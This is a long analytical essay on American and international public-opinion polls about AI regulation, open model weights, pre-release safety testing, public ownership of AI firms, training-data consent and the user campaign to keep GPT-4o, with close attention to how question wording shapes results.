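Pew's long-running question shows an earlier and larger change. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The "more excited" share has halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9%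 in 2026. The concerned share dipped in 2025 and recovered in 2026, in line with Jones and Gallup, but a two-point change could be chance.

The worsening of public opinion of AI in 2026 is probably real but smaller than the change in 2023, and it may have paused for part of the year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported that 42% of respondents in spring expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. In summer the share was 39%, a difference within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

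Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people about AI's impact on the country in both waves, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the answers lined up perfectly. Many people therefore gave a somewhat different answer the second time, even though the overall results hardly changed. Some had presumably changed their minds, while others may have had no settled view.

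### Rules, and who should write them

Annenberg also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In summer, 68% said too little and 8% said too much. In spring, 65% had said too little, and the increase could be due to chance. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) said too little.

In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Respondents chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. The wording favours that answer, since few people will openly rank the public interest second. But when AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, innovation still ranked lower, with about half rating its promotion highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control. The Future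 of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found strong support for slow and heavily regulated development in its poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025.

Most people who want more regulation of AI have little confidence in the government to regulate it well. In the February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 5% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, 20% had some, and 67% had not too much or none, up from 62% in August 2024. In May, about two-thirds of respondents to a CBS News poll doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI. People can think the government has done too little and still expect it to regulate badly.

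Much of this distrust seems to depend on who holds power. Between Pew's two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In Jones's daily data, Republican support for AI development has exceeded Democratic support since December 2024. He suggests that partisans may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party governs.

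Americans trust companies on AI little more than they trust the government. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Republicans had become a little more trusting and Democrats a little less. Only 27% of adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Trust was lower in a poll of 2,257 likely voters that Tavern Research conducted for the campaign group Demand Progress in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". The lower numbers are not surprising, because safety is a narrower test than responsible use and Demand Progress wanted Congress to protect state AI laws. The results still point in the same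 direction as those from Pew and Gallup, which have no such campaign to support.

The public agrees much less on who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Annenberg offered only two choices in its spring wave, and 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Fox News' longer list of options produced a near tie rather than a clear winner, so neither result is good evidence of a settled preference.

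The industry came first on the Fox News list even though it is distrusted. In the May poll, 54% said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing with the issue, slightly more than the 51% who said so of the federal government. Some voters may think that only the companies understand the technology well enough to oversee it. "Responsibility" could also mean the duty to prevent harm rather than the authority to set the rules, and people who distrust the companies would readily assign them that duty.

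About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither political party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Poll results differ most on what Americans would give up for a slower pace. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But respondents to the September 2026 Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the danger to humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

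Wording probably explains much of the difference. Voters in the Fox News poll could choose caution without accepting that the United States would lose anything. Politico's question included a downside to caution, which many respondents would not accept. AP-NORC instead had people rate several goals separately. Slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, well below the shares for human control and protecting workers. These ratings show which goals people value more, but not what they would do if the goals conflicted.

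An agreement between countries might remove the need to choose between caution and staying ahead, but Americans are divided on that too. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. A politician can truthfully cite a large majority for caution and, from a different question, strong support for staying ahead. The polls don't show which the public would put first if slowing down had visible drawbacks.

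### Other countries

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most Americans say AI's current effect on society is mixed, but 35% call it negative and 10% call it positive.

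Older figures on trust in government have a similar pattern. In a 17-country study that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, cited by Axios, 86% of respondents in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Japan's figure is close to those of the two Western countries, so the pattern does not hold across all of Asia. China's figure may be too high, because people who live under censorship may not tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

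Some of the contrast probably comes from who answers. International polls usually recruit online, and in countries where many people are offline or poor, respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population, and may also be more hopeful about technology. The broad finding that emerging economies are more hopeful than rich ones seems reliable, since it appears in surveys that asked different questions, but a country's exact rank is much less reliable.

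Surveys on the same topic can also give very different results. KPMG's 49% for the United States is about twice the 25% who told Pew in 2026 that they had at least some confidence in the government on AI. Confidence may have fallen in the three years between the surveys, but KPMG and Pew asked different questions, so their numbers do not show a trend. Only comparisons between countries within one survey are fair.

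Support for regulating AI varies less between countries than optimism about it. In KPMG's survey of 17 countries, 71% of respondents thought AI regulation necessary, including people in countries that were hopeful about the technology. Evidence beyond that survey is thin. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review that draws mainly on American and British surveys, warns against applying its findings to other parts of the world.

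### From general attitudes to model release

None of these questions mentions model weights, and most respondents have had little reason to think about them. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and 44% use ChatGPT, which does not involve handling model files. Pollsters also avoid technical language. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that the center would not use a term like "algorithmic bias" with the general public, and that around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI. A pollster who asked about open weights would have to explain them first, and the explanation could easily influence the answers.

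Distrust of AI companies is a poor guide to people's views on model release. Two people who think these firms cut corners would both tell Pew that they had "not too much" confidence in them. One may want the firms to publish their models, so that outside researchers can look for faults and no single firm can decide who gets access. The other may want a regulator to stop a careless firm from publishing a model it can never recall.

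Keeping a powerful model closed requires trusting the company, a government licensing system requires trusting officials as well, and publishing the weights requires trusting strangers. Most Americans doubt both companies and officials, and their answers to questions about AI in general do not show whether they would trust strangers any more.

The wish for a slower pace is only a little more informative about views on model release. Publishing a model spreads its abilities quickly, which gives people who say "too fast" a reason to object. But some of them may mean that a few rich companies are racing one another, and they could see free alternatives as a way to weaken those companies. Concern about jobs favors neither side, because an employer can replace a worker with a downloaded model as well as with a rented one. Even voters who want to beat China could disagree about release. Withholding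 weights keeps them from Chinese competitors, but Chinese laboratories publish strong models of their own, and developers who cannot get an American model may build on those instead.

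## Does the public want powerful models to be released openly?

Pollsters have rarely asked people whether companies should publish powerful models, and opinion in the few polls on the question leans against it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, paid for nearly all of these polls. In 2025 and 2026, no pollster appears to have asked a representative sample in any country directly about open weights or a ban on Chinese open models. Pollsters ask much more often about testing models before release, which large majorities favour.

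### The poll of September 2023

YouGov interviewed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023. Of these, 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. The announcement paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. In a note at the end, the institute explains that it meant the release of weights but simplified the question, "at a slight cost of technical precision", because it assumed that most respondents would not know the term.

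Simplifying was sensible, but the drawback may have been more than slight. People who had never heard the phrase "open sourcing" could have taken it to mean publishing the model's code, giving up ownership of it or letting everybody use it, as is already the case with ChatGPT. The 47% who were against it may not all have been opposing the same thing.

Sampling error does not explain opposition's 24-point lead. The published margin of error, 3.2 points, applies to a single percentage. For the gap between two answers from the same sample, the margin is 1.96 × √([0.47 + 0.23 − 0.24²] ÷ 1,118), or 4.7 points, and YouGov's weighting raises it to about 5. Opposition therefore led by between 19 and 29 points. Opt-in panels can have larger errors, but if both figures were off in the institute's favour by 5.8 points, the average Pew found for such panels, opposition would still have led by about 12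 points.

Another 30% took neither side. They would have had to split nine to one in favour of open release to make the two camps equal, which is unlikely. But when three in ten voters won't pick a side, many of the others probably don't hold their views strongly.

### Later questions about openness

The institute surveyed 1,040 Americans on the subject again in late June 2024. TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but printed no percentage on that point. It also described open-source AI as releasing a model's source code, which is not the same as releasing its weights. In the figures TIME did print, which were about foreign adversaries, 63% of voters said exporting powerful models to countries such as China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed.

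A month later the institute polled voters on an argument by JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, that open-source AI would counter political bias in the technology. Robertson (2024) reported in a Politico newsletter, *What voters want on AI from Trump*, that only 31% of Trump's voters agreed, though they were the group most likely to. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of them disagreed, because many may have been unsure, as 30% of the same voters were when asked about power generation.

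In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,018 likely voters in California which of two dangers worried them more. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 54% chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, while 31% chose power concentrating in big technology companies and closed models. The question is probably the fairest summary of the dispute over openness that any pollster has put to voters, since a critic of AI regulation helped write the survey. But it only asked respondents to rank two fears, and someone who worries most about criminals might also think that defenders need open models to keep up with them.

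The closest question from 2025 was about exports. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* shows that in January, 63% of 1,228 respondents said Congress should make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, 15% said it should not, and 23% didn't know. Respondents had read that critics thought such a law would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI. In June 2026, 64% of likely voters supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Support has stayed at 63% or 64% for two years across three differently worded questions.

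Taken literally, a ban on exporting powerful models would also ban publishing their weights, because people abroad could download them. But most respondents were probably picturing a sale or a shipment, and a passing reference to open source would not have corrected that impression.

### Opinions on Chinese models

Open models from China became a political issue in the United States in 2026. By late July, officials in Washington were considering measures that could amount to a ban, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. The public had not been following closely. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines worldwide, Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation. Most (57%) had never heard of DeepSeek, and another 26% had heard of it but didn't know much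 about it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the same voters whether the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips to China (73% agreed) and whether Chinese progress in AI was a threat, but not whether Americans should be free to download Chinese models. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure.

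The only survey that came close to covering a ban is almost worthless as a measure of public opinion. CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, posted a questionnaire on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms in July 2026 and collected 4,717 replies in 24 hours. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 89.6% thought AI models could develop quickly only through open use, and that 82.1% thought limiting open models or foreign AI firms in the name of national security or intellectual property would harm the whole field. Anyone who visited the page could answer, so the figures describe only those in CGTN's audience who chose to respond to statements it had written, and no margin of error can be calculated.

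Polls on banning TikTok, a Chinese-owned app that Americans know far better than DeepSeek, give some idea of how opinion on banning Chinese models might change. Pew Research Center (2025) asked random samples of adults four times whether the government should ban TikTok. Support fell from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn and 32% in summer 2024, then stood at 34% in early 2025. At least 28% were not sure each time. If support for banning a familiar app can fall 12 points in about six months, a single poll on banning Chinese models would soon be out of date.

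### Why wording matters so much

When people are asked about something familiar, such as whether they approve of the president, they mostly report a view they already hold. On an unfamiliar subject, they have to make up an answer on the spot, based mostly on the question itself. In a well-known American experiment of the late 1970s, researchers asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion. They probably guessed from the name what such a law might do.

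AI polls have shown the same effect several times, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people twice in the same survey whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share who preferred such policies rose by 14 points, to 33%.

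The alternative a poll offers can affect answers as much as the facts it presents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in the institute's June 2026 poll, 57% of respondents wanted to ban new data centers from their community when the other choice was to allow them with no rules for AI. When the other choice was to allow them with safety rules and job protections, 38% of the same respondents wanted the ban, which was worded identically.

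The July 2024 poll that Robertson reported included a similar pair of questions. By 15 points, respondents said a second Trump administration should prioritise keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China. The institute then asked them to choose between a model described as more secure and a defence against Chinese competition, and one described as less secure but possibly better for free speech. They chose the first by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI. That may be true, but the question was loaded against it. Anyone who favoured free speech had to accept a less secure model, while competing with China, which respondents had ranked below safety in the first question, was now combined with security.

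Even a single pollster's trend can mislead if the question's wording changes. In January 2025, 52% told the institute that they cared more about keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies than about giving developers freedom to innovate. In June 2026 the share was 71%. Some of that rise may be real, but between the two polls the institute added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the option about enemies, which gave voters who cared mainly about American strength a new reason to choose it.

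### "Powerful", "anyone" and "open source"

No published poll about model release has varied the key terms in its question one at a time, so the effect of each term is a matter of judgment.

The word "powerful" probably raises opposition the most. It prompts respondents to think of danger, and it narrows the question to a minority of published models, since most are small. A voter who objects to publishing a powerful model may not object to publishing an old, small one such as Google's BERT. The institute had good reason to use the word, because the policy dispute is mainly about the most capable models. But people who quote the 47% as opposition to open-source AI in general are leaving out a qualifier that probably affected the result.

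"Anyone" is accurate, since anyone can download published weights, but it is likely to make people think of criminals before they think of students or hospitals. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, used the word when he announced the 2023 result, saying the public was wary of powerful models spreading to "anyone who can get their hands on them". A supporter of open release would talk about researchers and small businesses, which would also be accurate and would probably draw more support.

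"Open source" has a long and mostly favourable history among programmers. Most voters don't know that history, and "open" may sound attractive to some of them and careless to others. Using the term in a poll question probably increases "not sure" answers more than it increases support or opposition.

A pollster could cheaply test the effect of wording by showing one version of the question to a random half of the sample and another version to the rest. With 1,118 respondents, each half would have 559 people, and a difference of more than about 6 points between them would be unlikely to arise by chance. If sponsors have run this experiment, they have not published the results.

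### Four polls on one California bill

Polls by different sponsors got different answers most clearly in the summer of 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill, and some of the polls mentioned their objection.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians in July, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the results. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, had Bold Decision interview 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) sets out that poll's questions and results. In September the AI Policy Institute wrote new questions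 with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI.

| Poll | Case for the bill in the question | Case against it in the question | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Powerful models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Scaremongering and red tape; companies will leave; small and open-source developers suffer most | 59% | 20% | 22% |
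| Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | None | Fines for small startups; companies, investment and jobs will leave | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Powerful models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power will concentrate in the industry; harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The Chamber's respondents opposed the bill by 18 points, and five weeks later the joint poll's respondents supported it by 37. Voters had not changed their minds that fast. Bold Decision first told its respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. It then told them that startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", without mentioning that the bill was about safety. A Chamber spokeswoman, Denise Davis, told The American Prospect that the wording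 came from the bill itself and highlighted its financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but respondents who read only about them had little reason to support it.

The institute's July question was much better for including both sides, but the institute chose both sides' arguments, and "fear mongering" is not the most persuasive argument a critic could make. The September poll matters because Ball had no motive to weaken the case against the bill. Its respondents read that opponents consider open-source AI essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Support was about the same as in July, and the 5-point rise in opposition is within the margin of error. The institute's July lead therefore doesn't seem to have come from a weak version of the opposing case.

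The lead shrank later in the September poll. After respondents weighed a longer list of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they learned which well-known people were on each side, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The opposition gained ground as respondents heard more, which is a reason to doubt that the 37-point lead would have survived a real campaign.

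The AI Policy Institute also polled Californians while the AI company Anthropic was lobbying for changes to the bill. It found 65% in favour of the text as it stood and 25% against (*Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*).

Sponsors can also create opposite impressions without using loaded words. In November 2025, 75% of 1,978 registered voters told TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, that they wanted a single national AI policy. Seven months later, when the AI Policy Institute asked about state laws, only 16% said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, while half would let states act until Congress does. Both results could be right, because people may like the idea of one national policy and still want their state's protections until it arrives. But a senator who had seen only the TechNet poll might conclude that voters want Congress to strike down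 state laws now.

### Testing before release

Pollsters have found much firmer support for checking models before release than for any position on openness. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In it, 68% preferred a formal safety review before companies can widely release the most advanced models, while 20% preferred "light-touch oversight", in which companies test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong.

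Before answering, respondents read that the review might resemble the process for approving new drugs. This comparison makes the proposal more appealing, since drug approval is familiar and most people want medicines tested, but it doesn't seem to have made much difference, because questions without it produced similar results. After reading arguments on both sides, 65% of respondents supported formal review, and 71% supported a bill to require safety tests before release. The lowest figure was 59%, for government experts testing models for national security risks.

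Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports much higher support from a survey of 1,690 adults a week later. It found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 11% opposed it. It also found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system's release.

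Some of the difference from the institute's 68% comes from the format. Verasight's percentages for and against add up to 100, which leaves no room for people without an opinion. Excluding the 12% who were unsure in the institute's poll raises its figure to 77%. Verasight also asked about "independent" reviewers, while the institute's respondents were choosing a government process. They had just read that regulation might slow innovation, so their choice involved a tradeoff.

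Verasight's own survey shows how much it matters to let respondents say they have no opinion. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, the government or Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic. Nearly everybody wants someone to check that models are safe, but most people have no settled view on who should do it.

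The most careful test of these opinions comes from the University of Maryland, where researchers have respondents read a briefing and judge arguments for and against a proposal before deciding. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% favoured having the government test AI programs before they are put into use in 2025, compared with 81% a year earlier. Respondents found the argument that regulation would harm innovation persuasive, but most still chose regulation. The briefing was not perfectly neutral, since the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which ran the survey, lists AI failures such as biased decisions and broken regulations. Even so, the method makes it less likely that people were approving a phrase they had never thought about.

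### Does support for review extend to open weights?

None of these questions about testing mentions weights, so a respondent could support both review and open release. In January 2025, 73% of the institute's respondents preferred a system in which companies can release an advanced model only after a government board certifies that they have dealt with extreme risks, while 7% preferred no regulation. Under the certification system, a company could still publish the weights of any model that passed.

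When people read "release", they probably picture a new version of ChatGPT, since most Americans who use AI do so through apps. The comparison with drugs fits an app fairly well because a company can correct or withdraw an app and a regulator can withdraw a drug. It fits published weights badly, since nobody can recall them. A review of open weights would also have to test the model with its safeguards removed, which a review designed for apps could leave out.

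These differences mostly strengthen the case for review when a company plans to publish the weights. People who want officials to check a product that its maker can fix would presumably want at least as much checking for one that its maker can't fix. It is harder to guess how many would also want the weights kept private, because that depends on what they think of the benefits of open models, and none of the questions about review describes any benefits.

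Voters' opinions on shutdown are harder to reconcile with open release. In the June 2026 poll, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Downloaded copies have no such switch, so anyone who holds that view strictly should oppose publishing those systems' weights. Few respondents were probably thinking about downloads, though. In its July 2024 survey on SB 1047, the institute asked about a narrower requirement, that developers be able to shut down the copies of a model they still hold. 73% of Californians supported it and 6% opposed it. Developers could meet that requirement and still publish their models.

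## Does the public see AI as a product or as a common resource?

Few Americans have a settled view on publishing model weights, but many have opinions about who should own AI, profit from it and decide its future. People who see AI as a product think of it as a service sold by an owner who decides how it works and is responsible when it goes wrong. People who see it as a common resource think the public should help make and govern it, perhaps because the public wrote the text it learned from.

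Seeing AI as a product or as a common resource is compatible with either open or closed models, though the product view seems to favour closed models and the common-resource view open ones. A company can sell services built on a model it has published, and a community can share a model among its members without giving it to outsiders.

### What makes a commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that prevent overuse of a shared resource without selling it or handing it to the state. Many people instead picture a commons as a pasture that nobody controls and that everyone's cattle soon strip bare. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots each year and then moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves, since a man had good reason to object if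 he found another boat in a good spot on his day to use it.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted defined who belonged, let the users help change the rules, had someone watch for cheating, and punished first offences mildly.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can take a copy, nobody watches what they do with it, and users have no vote on what the company trains next. Free download therefore does not make a model a commons, although campaigners often call it one.

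A model also differs from a fishery in that copying it doesn't use it up, so its users would not need to take turns. They would still need rules for what can run out, such as the money to train a successor and people's willingness to keep contributing data. They might also want rules against misuse, which mostly harms people outside the group.

### AI as a product

Most people who use AI use a company's app. Among adults who had heard of at least one AI tool, 46% had used Google's Gemini in the previous 30 days and 45% had used ChatGPT, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Only 3% had used DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. In the same survey, 37% of adults said AI companies did more harm than good and 27% said the reverse, close to the figures for oil and gas companies (40% and 25%).

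Many people also expect the owner of an AI model to control what customers do with it. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, while the US Department of War was threatening Anthropic over its refusal to lift limits on military use. According to ITIF's *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制* (2026), a copy of the results on a Chinese report site, 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. A smaller majority, 53%, said AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% sided with the military.

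Taken at face value, these answers count against publishing the weights of powerful models, since a company can't enforce limits on copies it doesn't control. But respondents were choosing between a company and the military, and 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Only 14% trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board and 25% were not sure.

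The public sided with the government when the question was about safety. Verasight asked in June who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about whether AI is safe. The government was chosen by 49%, about three times as many as chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. People most likely side with whoever is holding the technology back. In February that was Anthropic, which wanted limits on the military's use of AI. In a dispute over safety, people probably imagine an official stopping a careless firm.

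### Owning half the companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make the public a major shareholder in AI companies. Firms with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a 50% tax in stock, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The stock would go into a public fund that Sanders estimates would be worth about $7 trillion.

Verasight used a split sample to test support for making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. When the question attributed the proposal to "a Senator", 69% of 849 randomly chosen respondents supported it. When the question named Sanders, 64% of the other 841 supported it. Pollsters have not published this kind of experiment on model release.

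Naming Sanders may have made no difference overall, because chance could produce a gap of about 5 points with samples of this size and Verasight's weighting. It probably did make a difference among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026). If about a third of each half was Republican, a gap of more than about 10 points is unlikely to be chance.

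The 69% figure probably overstates how many people want this policy. Respondents could not answer "don't know", which more than a third of them chose on other questions in the survey, and only 21% strongly supported the plan. The question also did not mention any drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several objections, including that the plan would violate property rights and discourage investment.

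Earlier that month, Verasight asked a different sample to tick any AI policies on a list that they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular was a tax on AI that would pay people a dividend, which 39.9% ticked (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). This is milder than taking half of a company's stock. People generally tick fewer items on a list than they approve when asked about each one, but the result suggests that sharing the profits is a priority for a large minority and acceptable to many others.

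Owning shares would give the public money and perhaps votes at company meetings, but not copies of the models. A fund that held half of OpenAI would have a financial reason to keep the company's best models closed, because publishing them would give away the source of the fund's earnings. Similarly, Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and they don't expect to receive oil as well. Support for public ownership is good evidence that people think they deserve a share of AI's profits, but weak evidence that they want the weights published.

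### A say in how AI develops

Voters of both parties want ordinary Americans, rather than Silicon Valley's billionaires, to determine how AI develops, according to a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. Fortune published Gioino's (2026) interview with him, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, the day before Gold's article.

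The poll question made agreement almost certain, because hardly anyone would tell a pollster that billionaires should decide. "The public should decide" could mean electing different politicians, holding a referendum, setting up a citizens' panel or passing a law. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. They may well want a say in decisions about AI, but few seem likely to spend much time taking part.

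The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. RAND then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a partnership between countries, no oversight, or none of the above.

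The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked a partnership of either kind, ahead of the US government or private firms acting alone. Sargent and colleagues found this striking because most of the same people thought it very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

Preferences also varied with how much people cared about monitoring. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing an international partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" by about 27%. Sargent and colleagues describe a world without oversight as one in which any startup, researcher or hobbyist with the weights and enough computing power could run a powerful model. Open release allows something close to this, but respondents saw only the words "no oversight necessary"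 and may not have thought of it.

Some people who chose "none of the above" may have disliked every option, though Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion. The list did not include a non-profit, a cooperative or any body of ordinary users, so people who wanted AI run as a commons in Ostrom's sense had nothing to pick. The preference for partnerships shows that many people would rather not leave AI to a single owner, but a partnership of governments and large companies can be just as remote from the people who use AI.

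### Whose words trained the model?

Training data provides the strongest argument that AI belongs to everyone. Companies train models on text and images that millions of people made, mostly without asking them. Some people conclude that companies should ask and pay each of these people, as they would any other supplier. Others conclude that a model made from everybody's work should belong to everybody. The first view gives people control over the work they made, while common ownership could go ahead without any one person's permission.

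In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be permitted to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against it and 31% in favour.

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see getting permission as slow and expensive, and that their careers benefit from faster progress. Members of the public have less to gain, and some fear that AI will replace them.

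Loakman and Lin's sample was small and self-selected. They recruited through university email lists, Reddit, other social media and a site where people answer one another's surveys. Most respondents were European, and the sample included far fewer practitioners than University College London's survey of AI researchers. The exact percentages are unreliable, but if the public were evenly divided, only a very unusual sample would oppose the practice by 90% to 4%.

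Publishing a model's weights does not settle this complaint and may make it worse. If a novelist objects to one company using her books, anyone who downloads the model could then use what it learned from them, and no court could recall the copies. On the other hand, she would no longer have to pay to use a model trained on her own work. Loakman and Lin speculate that copyright holders would be more willing to license their work for models that people can use for free, but they did not ask respondents about this.

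### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users claiming a right to a model is the protest over GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and many people liked its warm, chatty style. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers choose GPT-4o again.

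At first the protesters mainly wanted the service back. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 X accounts during nine days that August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% an emotional attachment to it. Many also resented losing the choice of model, and some complained as customers: "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese and English from people who wanted the earlier model back as an option.

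On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because free users could not select GPT-4o. As the removal date approached, some of them began to ask for the model's weights.

The #keep4o movement demanded in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that OpenAI restore access to GPT-4o, release its "text-only weights" and apologise. It called the model "a public utility, not just a private asset" and wanted the weights "placed in the public commons". The main reason it gave was that disabled and neurodivergent users depended on the model. It also argued that OpenAI should let others run GPT-4o if the company no longer found it worth running.

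Two petitions also asked for the weights. *Save GPT-4o* proposed a non-commercial research licence so that the community could preserve and study the model. It pointed out that Anthropic had promised to preserve the weights of its own retired models, but that promise did not include publishing them. *Open Source GPT-4o* described the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent people and noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had published older versions of its Grok model.

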